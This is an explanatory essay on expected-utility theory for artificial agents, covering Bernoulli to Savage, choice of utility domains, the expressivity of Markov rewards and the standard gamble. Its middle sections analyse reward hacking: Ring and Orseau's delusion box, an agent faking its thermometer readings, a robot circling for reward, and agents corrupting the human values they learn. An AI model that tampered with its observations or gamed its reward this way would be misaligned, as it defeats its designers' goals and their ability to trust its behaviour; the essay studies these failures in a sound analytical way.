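# Expected-utility maximisation as a rule for agents that deliberate: utility over histories and subjective probability

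## What the rule says and where it came from

Expected-utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions when the chooser is not certain what each will lead to. The chooser gives every possible course of events a number for how desirable it is. For each action, it multiplies each of these numbers by the probability of that course of events if it takes the action, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum. Philosophers study the rule as a theory of rational choice, economists use it to explain things like the demand for insurance, and some AI researchers use it to define what an ideal artificial agent would do.

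An agent here is any system that receives observations and produces actions, such as a person or a program with a camera and a motor. A *deliberative* agent chooses its actions by reasoning about a model of its surroundings. An ordinary thermostat closes a switch when the reading falls below a mark, without predicting anything, so it is not deliberative. Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2005), the slides of a talk, describes a deliberative version with the same thermometer and heater. This agent predicts the temperatures that would result from each way of running the heater and picks the way that keeps the room closest to the target.

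Such an agent evaluates a *history*, which is one complete course of events from the first moment considered to the last. For Hay's heating agent, a history is a sequence of room temperatures. For another agent, it could be everything that happens in the universe over a period of years. The agent's *interaction history*, the record of its actions and observations, may cover only part of the history, since a room can be cold in a corner that has no thermometer.

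Two more pieces complete the set. A *utility function* gives each possible history a real number stating how desirable that history is to the agent. A *subjective probability*, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 stating how strongly the agent believes something. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

Here *a* is one of the actions open to the agent and *h* is a history. Σₕ means adding up what follows it for every possible history. P(h | a) is the agent's probability that *h* will be the actual history, given that it takes action *a*, and U(h) is the utility of that history. For any one action the probabilities sum to 1, so EU(a) is a weighted average of utilities. The agent calculates EU(a) for every available action and takes the action with the highest value, or any one of them if several tie.

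Decision theorists disagree about what "given" means here. Evidential decision theorists read P(h | a) as an ordinary conditional probability, so an action scores well if it is good evidence that a good history is under way. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two camps disagree in some strange cases. In the best known, a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on her forecast of the agent's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the camps agree when the action carries no information about facts outside the agent's control and both assign the same probability to each outcome once the action and those facts are settled. Most everyday decisions come close enough to meeting these conditions for the two camps to agree.

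### A robot that looks for pets

Hay's toy example is a robot that goes out to find a pet. It has two actions to choose from.

| What the robot finds | Probability under action 1 | Probability under action 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 0.60 | 0 | 10 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Spider | 0.40 | 0.05 | −10 |

Strictly speaking, each row is a whole class of histories. Every course of events in which the robot finds a turtle gets a 10, whatever else happens in it. The sums are short:

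EU(action 1) = 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × (−10) = 2

EU(action 2) = 0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × (−10) = 3.5

So the robot takes action 2, which has no chance of producing a turtle, even though a turtle has the highest utility on the list. The large risk of a spider lowers action 1's expected utility by 4 points, and the chance of a turtle does not make up for it.

The table lists the robot's goals in one column and its beliefs in the others, and a designer can change either without changing the other. If the owner stops minding spiders and resets their utility from −10 to 0, action 1 has an expected utility of 6 and action 2 has 4. The robot switches to action 1, although its estimates of what each action will turn up are the same as before. If the spider utility stays at −10 but the robot learns that action 1 yields a turtle three times in four and a spider the rest of the time, action 1 comes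 to 5 and action 2 to 3.5. The robot again switches to action 1, this time with its goals unchanged. (It switches once the spider utility rises above about −5.7 in the first case, or the turtle probability rises above 0.675 in the second.) Someone who saw only the switch could not tell whether the robot's goals or its beliefs had changed.

Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, treats the separation of preferences from beliefs as a key feature of the model. The utility function encodes the agent's preferences, the probability distribution encodes its beliefs, and the agent uses the two in very different ways. After each action, the agent compares the result with its forecast and revises its model of the world, but it leaves its utility function unchanged. For example, a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins may learn that an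 opening it often plays leads to defeat, but those defeats are not evidence that losing is desirable.

### Prescription, description, representation

People use the same formula for different purposes, and many arguments about it go wrong because the parties have different purposes in mind. An example from Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* helps to distinguish them. She imagines deliberating whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. She thinks it 50 per cent likely that the boat is seaworthy. The year at sea has a utility of 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. Going to sea therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, more than the 100 for staying at home.

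Thoma can use the formula as a prescription, doing the sum and then packing. An onlooker can use it as a description. An economist who knows her utilities and probabilities, for example, can predict that she will go without thinking that she ought to go or that she does any arithmetic. The formula can also represent preferences after the fact. Somebody who knows only Thoma's preferences among options and gambles looks for utilities and probabilities that would generate them. If such numbers exist, she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility, even if nothing in her head corresponds to the numbers.

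Thoma further divides the prescriptive use into guiding choices and judging them. An action can have the highest expected utility even if the person chose it out of habit. The rule could even be a good standard for judging choices but a poor guide to making them, if most people are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb.

The theory describes human behaviour poorly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concedes that it makes faulty predictions in many real situations, and Hay remarks of his own formula, "Humans don't work like this". Writers disagree about how far this weakens the theory as a prescription. The encyclopedia entry argues that how people do choose cannot settle how they should. Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejects this separation because he thinks the best-known argument that people ought to maximise expected utility relies on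 assumptions that experiments have refuted. His objection bears on whether the rule should be called "rational", but an engineer could still build a machine that follows it.

For a deliberative agent with explicit goals and beliefs, the prescriptive use of expected utility is the one that matters. Such an agent contains a utility function and probabilities, and consults them before it acts. If an outsider could fit utilities and probabilities to its behaviour, that would show much less, because the same fit could hold for a system that contains neither.

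### From gambling to artificial agents

Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English translation of a Latin paper of 1738, proposed valuing a gamble by the average utility of its possible gains. Mathematicians at the time averaged the gains themselves. They multiplied each possible gain by the number of ways it could occur and divided the sum by the total number of cases. Bernoulli described a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The accepted rule values the ticket at 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the worth of a gamble cannot depend on the money alone.

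He also proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. With this utility, the ticket is worth only about 1,318 ducats to a man who owns 100, and anyone who owns less than 40,500 is better off selling it for 9,000.

A puzzle from Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas prompted the paper. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul's expected winnings are ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 and so on. Each term is half a ducat, so the sum is infinite, yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about three ducats to Paul if he owns ten and about six if he owns a thousand. The Genevan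 mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached much the same solution in a letter of 1728, using a square root instead of a logarithm, and Bernoulli quoted him generously.

According to the HET Website, the idea that extra wealth matters less the more one has became central to economics in the 1870s, but the rule of averaging utilities was much less readily accepted. One difficulty was that averaging requires knowing how strong a person's preferences are. Her choices between sure things can show that she prefers tea to coffee, but not by how much, and by the early twentieth century many economists thought that preferences were only a ranking.

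Bernoulli had also taken his probabilities for granted, since coins and lotteries supply them. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, addressed belief in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". As Thoma recounts, he assumed that people do what they think will get them what they want, and used this to infer the strength of their beliefs from their behaviour. In the simplest case, a prize is worth the same to someone whether or not it rains. If they don't care whether they get the prize if it rains or if it doesn't, they believe in rain to degree one half. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey moved some way from describing belief towards representing it. He replaced the psychological reading of such numbers with one on which they express a condition of consistency on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

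The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made utility numerical again in their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that Bernoulli had assumed a utility function over wealth, whereas they started from preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a stated probability for each. The size of the risk a person will take to get tea instead of coffee shows how much more she likes tea. They derived the utility function from a few axioms about such preferences. However, their probabilities were objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, and few decisions outside a casino involve stated chances of this kind.

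Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, brought the two lines together. He objected that if probability belongs only to repeatable events such as coin tosses, nobody can calculate which of several courses of action is the most promising in the light of the evidence. He therefore used "personal" probability, which he drew mainly from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. It measures one individual's confidence in a proposition, and two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ about it. Savage combined it with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility in a theory of an admittedly idealised person whose preferences satisfy a list of postulates. In his examples, the world this person is uncertain about can be as small as a single egg, which may be rotten, or as large as the entire past, present and future of the universe. He saw no harm in principle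 in using a larger world, but he found the whole universe hopelessly vague and thought modest worlds fitted to the problem were often more convenient. Hay's table, with its four possible results of a search, describes a modest world of this kind.

Artificial intelligence researchers adopted a rule that was already fully developed. Hay names three books as his main inspiration, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* of 2004. Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximises the total reward it expects to receive. Hay kept the maximisation but generalised the goal, so that the utility function could score any feature of the world the designer cares about. Omohundro drew directly on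 von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage. He argued that their rational economic agent is a poor model of people but would turn out to be a much better model of machines.

Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage all derived numbers from preferences a person already had, whereas the designer of an artificial agent has to supply the numbers. According to Hay, the designer must specify which observations, actions and effects are possible, how the environment will respond to the agent's actions, what a complete record of actions and observations implies about what really happened, and how good each possible effect is. He was least optimistic about specifying the utility function because, he wrote, people do not know what they want well enough to write it into a program.

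## Choosing what to score: final states, summed rewards or whole histories

Before writing a utility function, a designer has to decide what it will score. The set of things a function assigns values to is called its *domain*. The formula in the previous section uses whole histories as the domain. A designer may prefer something easier to describe or measure, but the agent will then pursue that instead. The table lists five candidate domains, with a version of each for the heating agent.

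| Domain | What a heating agent would score | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | The temperature at the end of the day | It is short to write, and it is enough when only the outcome matters |
| Sums of rewards | A number for each hour, added up over the day | One small function covers days of any length |
| Sequences of observations | The day's thermometer readings | The agent always has the information it needs to work out its score |
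| Histories of the world | The actual temperatures in the room through the day | It scores what the owner cares about |
| Propositions | Statements such as "the room was comfortable this evening" | Nobody has to describe a complete history |

### From final states to histories

Scoring the final state works well when only the end result matters. Hay gives the example of a batch computation, a program that runs once and produces an output. Final-state scoring also works for a chess player who cares only about winning, because her moves matter only through their effect on the result.

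Comfort is different, since people are in the room all day. Hay's utility function for a room with target temperature *g* is

U(t₁, t₂, …, t_N) = −(t₁ − g)² − (t₂ − g)² − … − (t_N − g)²

where t₁ is the temperature at the first time step and t_N the temperature at the last. The best possible score is 0. With a target of 20 degrees, the history 18, 19, 20 scores −(4 + 1 + 0) = −5 and the history 26, 20, 20 scores −36. Both end at 20. A utility function of the last temperature alone gives both of them 0, so an agent with that function would have no reason to avoid the hot start.

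A designer who wants to score only final states can get round this by including a record of the history in the state. If a meter on the wall adds up the squared errors during the day, the final state of the room includes the meter's reading of 5 or 36, and the agent can score that.

### Scoring what the agent cannot see

Hay calls whatever the designer chooses to score the *effect*. The agent receives only its observations, so it needs a way to get from a complete interaction history to the effect. Hay uses a probability for this, P(e | x), where *e* is an effect and *x* is a complete interaction history. If *a* stands for the agent's policy, the rule that says which action it takes after every possible interaction history, then

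P(e | a) = Σₓ P(e | x) × P(x | a)

The agent forecasts the interaction histories its policy could lead to and, for each one, works out what would probably have happened in the world. It then weights the utility of each effect by P(e | a), as before.

Hay's thermostat has a perfect thermometer, so its readings show the true temperatures. Suppose instead that the thermometer hangs near the heater and the owner sits in a far corner. After the readings 20, 20, 20, the agent might think it 75 per cent likely that the corner was at 20 throughout and 25 per cent likely that it stayed at 16. If the utility function scores the corner's temperature, this interaction history has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−48) = −12. A fan that was certain to even out the air would be worth 12 points to this agent, even if the readings stayed at 20. An agent that scored the readings would already have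 a perfect 0 and would see no use for the fan.

Another of Hay's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Certain small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. The agent observes one region of the board and sets the cells in another, but its utility is the number of gliders on the whole board through the whole run. To act well, it has to infer what is happening in places it never observes.

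This inference is harder to get right than ordinary prediction. An agent that predicts its next reading finds out one step later whether it was correct. If it expected 19 and the thermometer shows 21, it can revise its model of the heater. Hay points out that the agent cannot in general test P(e | x) this way, because it never has direct access to the effect. Putting a second thermometer in the corner helps, but it only adds another reading to the interaction history, and the agent still has to judge whether that thermometer is accurate. Two models of the room can predict the same value for every reading and still differ about the corner. No observation can then distinguish them, so the agent's conclusion about the corner depends on the assumptions it started with.

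### Agents that score their own observations

A designer can avoid the problem by scoring the observations. Omohundro's formula for a rational agent uses a utility function over the whole sequence of the agent's sensory inputs. In the reward-based agents Hay describes, part of each observation is a number, the reward, and the agent's utility is the sum of these rewards. The agent can calculate its utility from its interaction history alone and treat the rest of the world as a black box that turns actions into observations.

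An agent can often change its observations without changing what they are supposed to measure. Suppose the room is at 12 degrees all day but the agent warms the thermometer's bulb to 20. Three such steps get a perfect total of 0 if the utility function scores the readings, but 3 × (−64) = −192 if it scores the room's actual temperature.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the general case with an imaginary device they call the delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. Their agents are variants of Hutter's AIXI. One of them maximises the sum of its rewards, each between 0 and 1, and it can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step.

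Whether the agent will use the box depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let *p* be that probability, and let *m* be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once *p* exceeds 1 / (2 − *m*). If *m* is 0.6, that happens by the time *p* passes about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

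They reach the same conclusion about two other agents. An agent that wants its observations to meet some goal programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly programs the box to send it predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" and give full proofs only where they can.

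The word "delusion" is a little misleading for the heating agent, which may know that the room is at 12 degrees. Its utility function gives a high score to readings of 20, and it has found a reliable way to get them. More intelligence or better evidence would not change its mind, because it has made no mistake by the standard its designer gave it. If the utility function scores actions as well as observations, the designer can penalise warming the bulb, but she would also have to think of every other way of interfering with the thermometer.

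### Utility from a learned model

People don't usually judge how things are going by their current sensations alone. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He counts their happiness as part of how well things are going. Because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from knowing how they are.

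He proposes to build artificial agents in the same way. The agent first uses its interaction history to learn a model of its environment, including parts it does not observe. It then calculates utility from the states of that model. Several courses of events may fit the same interaction history, so the agent averages their utilities, weighting each by its probability under the model. This is the same sum that Hay uses, except that P(e | x) now comes from the learned model.

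Hibbard shows the effect in two small worlds. In the simpler one, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent earns a point whenever it guesses the next value correctly, and it can overwrite its own observation of the variable. If it leaves its observations alone, it can be sure of the next value on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 points per step. If it keeps overwriting them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. The agent chooses to keep observing because the points depend on the variable in the model, so a false observation of success earns nothing.

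The agent protects its senses here because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations. It would still gain nothing by deceiving itself. He acknowledges that his two examples do not prove that agents of this kind avoid the delusion box in general.

A harder problem is how to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. The designer has to describe what she cares about, and the agent has to find something in its model that matches the description. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find John Smith in its model, and then his health. A description may match nothing or several things. Hibbard concludes that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments, though he expects designers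 to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work there.

The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes the pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Even an accurate model does not make up for a badly chosen target. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes agents that learn what people value and then corrupt the source of those values. For instance, if utility depends on how highly people rate the world, the agent could change the people instead of the world. He suggests having the agent evaluate outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. The model-based approach removes the incentive to fake observations, but the agent can still exploit any gap between what the designer described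 and what she wanted.

### Can every goal be a sum of rewards?

Hay's thermostat utility is a sum of scores for single time steps. Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to act from rewards, relies on goals having this form. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of whatever people mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a numerical signal the agent receives. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

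Read loosely, the reward hypothesis is almost trivial. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that any utility function over finite interaction histories yields a reward for each step, namely the change in utility at that step. If the day so far has a utility of −4 and the next hour takes it to −5, the reward for that hour is −1. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole day minus the utility of the empty history. But the reward for an hour may depend on everything before it, so whoever calculates it may need to remember the whole day so far.

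The hypothesis is a stronger claim if the reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest step. A heating agent with ten possible readings and two heater settings then needs only 20 numbers to specify its reward. A utility function over the 24 hourly steps of a day has to cover 20²⁴ interaction histories, or about 1.7 × 10³¹. This saving is a large part of the appeal of rewards, but Markov rewards cannot express every preference over histories.

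In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer could convey to an agent through a Markov reward. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

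One of their examples has two states, with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states. For instance, a robot might walk back and forth between a north room and a south room and, on each visit, set the light on or off. Its owner wants exactly one room lit and does not mind which. The rewards for "on" and "off" are *n* and *n′* in the north room, and *s* and *s′* in the south room.

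| Policy (north, south) | Reward per round | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| On, off | n + s′ | Yes |
| Off, on | n′ + s | Yes |
| On, on | n + s | No |
| Off, off | n′ + s′ | No |

The two acceptable policies have a combined reward of n + n′ + s + s′, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The owner therefore cannot pick numbers that give both acceptable policies a higher reward than both unacceptable ones.

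Suppose she minds only when both rooms are dark. A reward of 1 for "on" and 0 for "off" gives the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and gives the dark policy 0. But if she insists that the three acceptable policies be equally good, then *n* must equal *n′* and *s* must equal *s′*, so the dark policy gets the same total as the others.

Bowling and colleagues identified the condition that such goals break. They start from preferences between lotteries over interaction histories, and they require these preferences to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which guarantee that some utility function represents them. They then add one more axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two interaction histories, A and B, and put the same step *t* in front of both. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

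U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) × (U(A) − U(B))

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step *t*. A shared first step may shrink the difference between two continuations or remove it altogether, but it may not enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest, for some Markov reward.

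The preferences of the robot's owner violate the axiom. The owner prefers lighting the south room to leaving it dark if the robot has just left the north room dark, but has the opposite preference if the robot has just lit the north room. At least one of these first steps must therefore reverse the owner's preference between the same two continuations, or create a preference where there was none, and no value of γ(t) between 0 and 1 allows that.

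The discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, which makes Markov rewards more flexible than a plain sum. Suppose a system cools a wine cellar where a single hour above 25 degrees ruins the wine. A plain sum that deducts a point for each hot hour would keep deducting points after the wine was ruined. With a variable discount, the designer can give a hot hour a reward of −1 and a γ of 0, so later hours don't count.

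The usual repair for the robot is to enlarge its state. If the robot remembers how it left the other room, its state can be "south room, with the north light on" instead of "south room". A reward of 1 for setting this room's light the opposite way then expresses the owner's goal. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 how to construct such states. In the worst case, though, the enlarged state has to contain the whole interaction history, and the reward is then no simpler than the utility function it replaced. The designer needs to know how much the agent must remember for a Markov reward to express a particular goal.

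Abel and colleagues also give an example of a goal that rewards cannot express, however much memory is added. Under the only acceptable policy, the agent stays in the left state for ever but would take a certain action if it were ever in the right state. A policy that differs only in what the agent would do in the right state produces exactly the same history, so no reward or other utility function over histories can rank one policy above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities. For example, the framework excludes the goal of having a guard robot that would call the fire brigade if there were a fire, when the building will never burn.

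Some goals cannot be represented by a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals that rule out incomparability and incommensurability. If two histories have real-number scores, the scores imply that one is better or that they are equally good, and that enough of one good thing can always make up for a loss of another. No pair of scores can represent the view that justice and mercy are sometimes not comparable. The same limit applies to every real-valued utility function, whatever its domain.

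Hard constraints can also produce preferences that no utility function over histories represents. Bowling and colleagues discuss agents that maximise one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Suppose an owner wants the warmest house she can get for an expected heating bill of at most £10. She prefers a cool house at £8 to a warm one at £15, because the warm one breaks the limit. If each option becomes a coin flip between that option and a cold house at £4, the expected bills are £6 and £9.50. Both are within the limit, so she now prefers the gamble that includes the warm house. Mixing both options with the same alternative has reversed her preference, which breaks one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms that such a utility function requires.

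A designer can give the agent several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards characterises it, and this includes the example of the robot and its lights. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressive power requires giving up at least one of their axioms. The agent would also have no single total to maximise, so the designer would have to supply another rule for choosing actions.

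Even when a sum of rewards can express a goal, designers may choose the wrong rewards. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designer wants it to explore, but it earns the most reward by driving in circles.

A further problem arises if the agent can end its history early. Under Hay's thermostat utility, a history that stops after one step at 18 degrees scores −4, which is higher than the −5 for 18, 19, 20. Hay fixes the number of steps, so his agent never faces this choice, but an agent that could shut itself down might choose the shorter history. Adding 100 points to every step leaves the ranking of equally long histories unchanged, but the short history now scores 96 and the full one 295. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions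 over interaction histories. The same question arises there because some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers stop making predictions after a finite time. If the designer interprets this as a chance of death, she must assign a utility to the history that ends there. With a sum of rewards, the missing steps count as 0, whether or not she intended that.

### Small worlds and propositions

Scoring whole histories of the world gives the designer the most freedom, but neither she nor the agent can list those histories. One heating day has 10³¹ interaction histories, which is too many for a table, and even these leave out everything the thermometer does not measure. In practice the agent has to work with a small world, such as the table for the robot that looks for pets.

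That table gave finding a turtle a utility of 10. Suppose the owner actually values a healthy turtle at 12 and a sick one at 2. Then 10 is correct if four turtles in five are healthy, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. But if action 1 leads to a pond where only half are healthy, the average falls to 7, and the expected utility of action 1 falls from 2 to 0.2. A trip to a good pet shop would need another number in the same row. The table gives exact results only if the average utility of each row is the same under every action.

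Savage recognised that a result treated as final in a small world is still uncertain in a larger one, and he had no general rule for deciding when a small world is large enough. He thought the choice might have to rest on judgement and experience.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that does not need a bottom layer of complete histories. It gives both probabilities and utilities to propositions, which can be as broad or as detailed as the agent likes. If A and B cannot both be true, their utilities must satisfy

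U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In this system, 10 can be exactly the right utility for "the robot finds a turtle", provided that it is consistent with the agent's utilities and probabilities for healthy and sick turtles. The more detailed proposition "the robot takes action 1 and finds a turtle" can have a utility of 7. The agent can start with broad propositions and divide them when a decision requires more detail.

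Utilities of propositions mix goals with beliefs, which the robot's table kept in separate columns. If the agent learns that turtles are often sick, the utility of finding a turtle falls, even though the owner cares about healthy and sick turtles exactly as before. Dividing "turtle" into "healthy turtle" and "sick turtle" separates goals from beliefs in this case, but Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further, so no level of division makes utilities free of belief.

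*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for assigning utility to propositions. It opposes the view that a rational agent must have a computable utility function over complete physical states of the universe. If utility depended on the positions of particles, the function would need a way to recognise beauty or consciousness in them. An agent that scores propositions can start from the things it already thinks about, such as tables and people.

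The post's other argument concerns an agent that gets 10 points if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a complete history. However many days pass without a push, the program has to keep checking, so it never finishes if the agent never pushes the button. But the agent can still calculate its expected utility at each moment without examining an endless history. Suppose it assigns probability ½ to never pushing the button, ¼ to pushing it on the first day, ⅛ to the second day, and so on. Its expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to ⅔ and the expected utility drops to about −3.3. After three such days, it is about −7.8.

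A review published under the post agrees that an agent's preferences should not depend on microscopic physics, but finds the proposed solution incomplete. It still needs to specify what language the propositions are in and how the agent should revise their utilities when it learns something. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and thinks the button example is too easy. Suppose a computer picks a program at random at the start and pushes the button if that program ever halts. The probability of any finite sequence of days is computable, but the probability that the button is ever pushed is not, because no general method can determine which programs halt. The agent then cannot calculate its expected utility for this proposition either.

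The reviewer would rather keep utility functions and define them over histories described in everyday terms. For example, the utility function could refer to people and their health, and physics would appear only in the agent's model of how people and other things behave.

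## Putting numbers on histories

A designer who defines utility over whole histories still needs a number for each one. People can usually rank histories, but few could look at one and say it is worth 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed measuring a preference by the risk a person will take for it, which lets the designer work out the number from that person's choices.

### The standard gamble

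Suppose a program will recommend treatments to a patient with chronic back pain. The best history he thinks possible is 20 more years in full health, and the worst is immediate death. The designer gives the best history a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To score 20 more years with the pain, she asks him to imagine a choice. He can keep the pain for certain, or he can accept a treatment that gives him the best history with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. He accepts at *p* = 0.95 and refuses at *p* = 0.5. She narrows the gap until, at *p* = 0.7, he no longer minds which he gets. The treatment then has an expected utility of

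0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and because he is indifferent, 20 years with the pain must also have a utility of 0.7. Health economists call this procedure the *standard gamble*, and *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement Among Patients* describes it in the same form.

The program can now use the number in decisions that the patient was never asked about. Suppose an operation has a 50 per cent chance of curing him, a 30 per cent chance of changing nothing and a 20 per cent chance of killing him. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71. Living with the pain has a utility of 0.70, so the program recommends the operation by a narrow margin.

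The 0.71 is also a probability. The patient thinks "no change" is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of full health and a 0.3 chance of death, so the designer can replace one with the other. The operation then becomes a simple gamble with a 0.71 chance of the best history and a 0.29 chance of the worst. On this scale, the expected utility of any action is the chance of the best history in an equally good gamble between the best and the worst. (The replacement is legitimate only if the patient's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.)

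If the designer later finds a history outside the range, she doesn't have to start again. The patient may think some conditions are worse than dying. If he is indifferent between immediate death and a treatment with a 20 per cent chance of full health and an 80 per cent chance of such a condition, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × U, so the condition's utility, U, is −0.25.

### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Suppose the designer multiplies every utility by a positive number *x* and adds any number *y*. Since the probabilities for an action sum to 1, every expected utility changes in the same way:

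Σₕ P(h | a) × (x × U(h) + y) = x × EU(a) + y

The ranking of the actions therefore stays the same. The robot that looks for pets assigned 10 to finding a turtle, 5 to a cat, 0 to nothing and −10 to a spider. Adding 10 and dividing by 20 turns these into 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Its two actions now score 0.6 and 0.675 instead of 2 and 3.5, so it still takes action 2.

Finding nothing had a utility of 0 on the old scale and has 0.5 on the new one, so the 0 did not mean that finding nothing was neutral. Lara Buchak, in a handbook chapter also titled *Decision Theory*, says that features such as the zero point are not "real" facts about an agent's utilities. Ratios of utilities have no meaning either, because a cat was worth half as much as a turtle on the old scale and is worth three quarters as much on the new one. Similarly, 20 °C is numerically twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit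 are 68 °F and 50 °F.

Comparisons of differences do have meaning. The step from a spider to a cat is three times the step from a cat to a turtle on both scales (15 against 5, and 0.75 against 0.25). This means the robot would give up a guaranteed cat for a gamble between a turtle and a spider only if the turtle were more than three times as likely as the spider.

A ranking alone is not enough to fix these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. These two utility functions put the results in the same order:

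| | Dry, no umbrella | Dry, with umbrella | Wet | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker A | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Walker B | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |

Leaving the umbrella is a standard gamble with a 0.4 chance of the best result. If each walker's worst result has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4. Being dry with an umbrella has a utility of 0.5 for walker A and about 0.33 for walker B, so A should take the umbrella and B should leave it.

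Researchers use the freedom to rescale. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* estimates people's utilities for death and five levels of life satisfaction from their choices between gambles. It reports the results with death at 0 and the best level at 1, but during the calculation it sets the level just above death to 1. It does this because some participants were so averse to risk that every level above death would otherwise have had a utility very close to 1, and rounding could have made the levels look equal.

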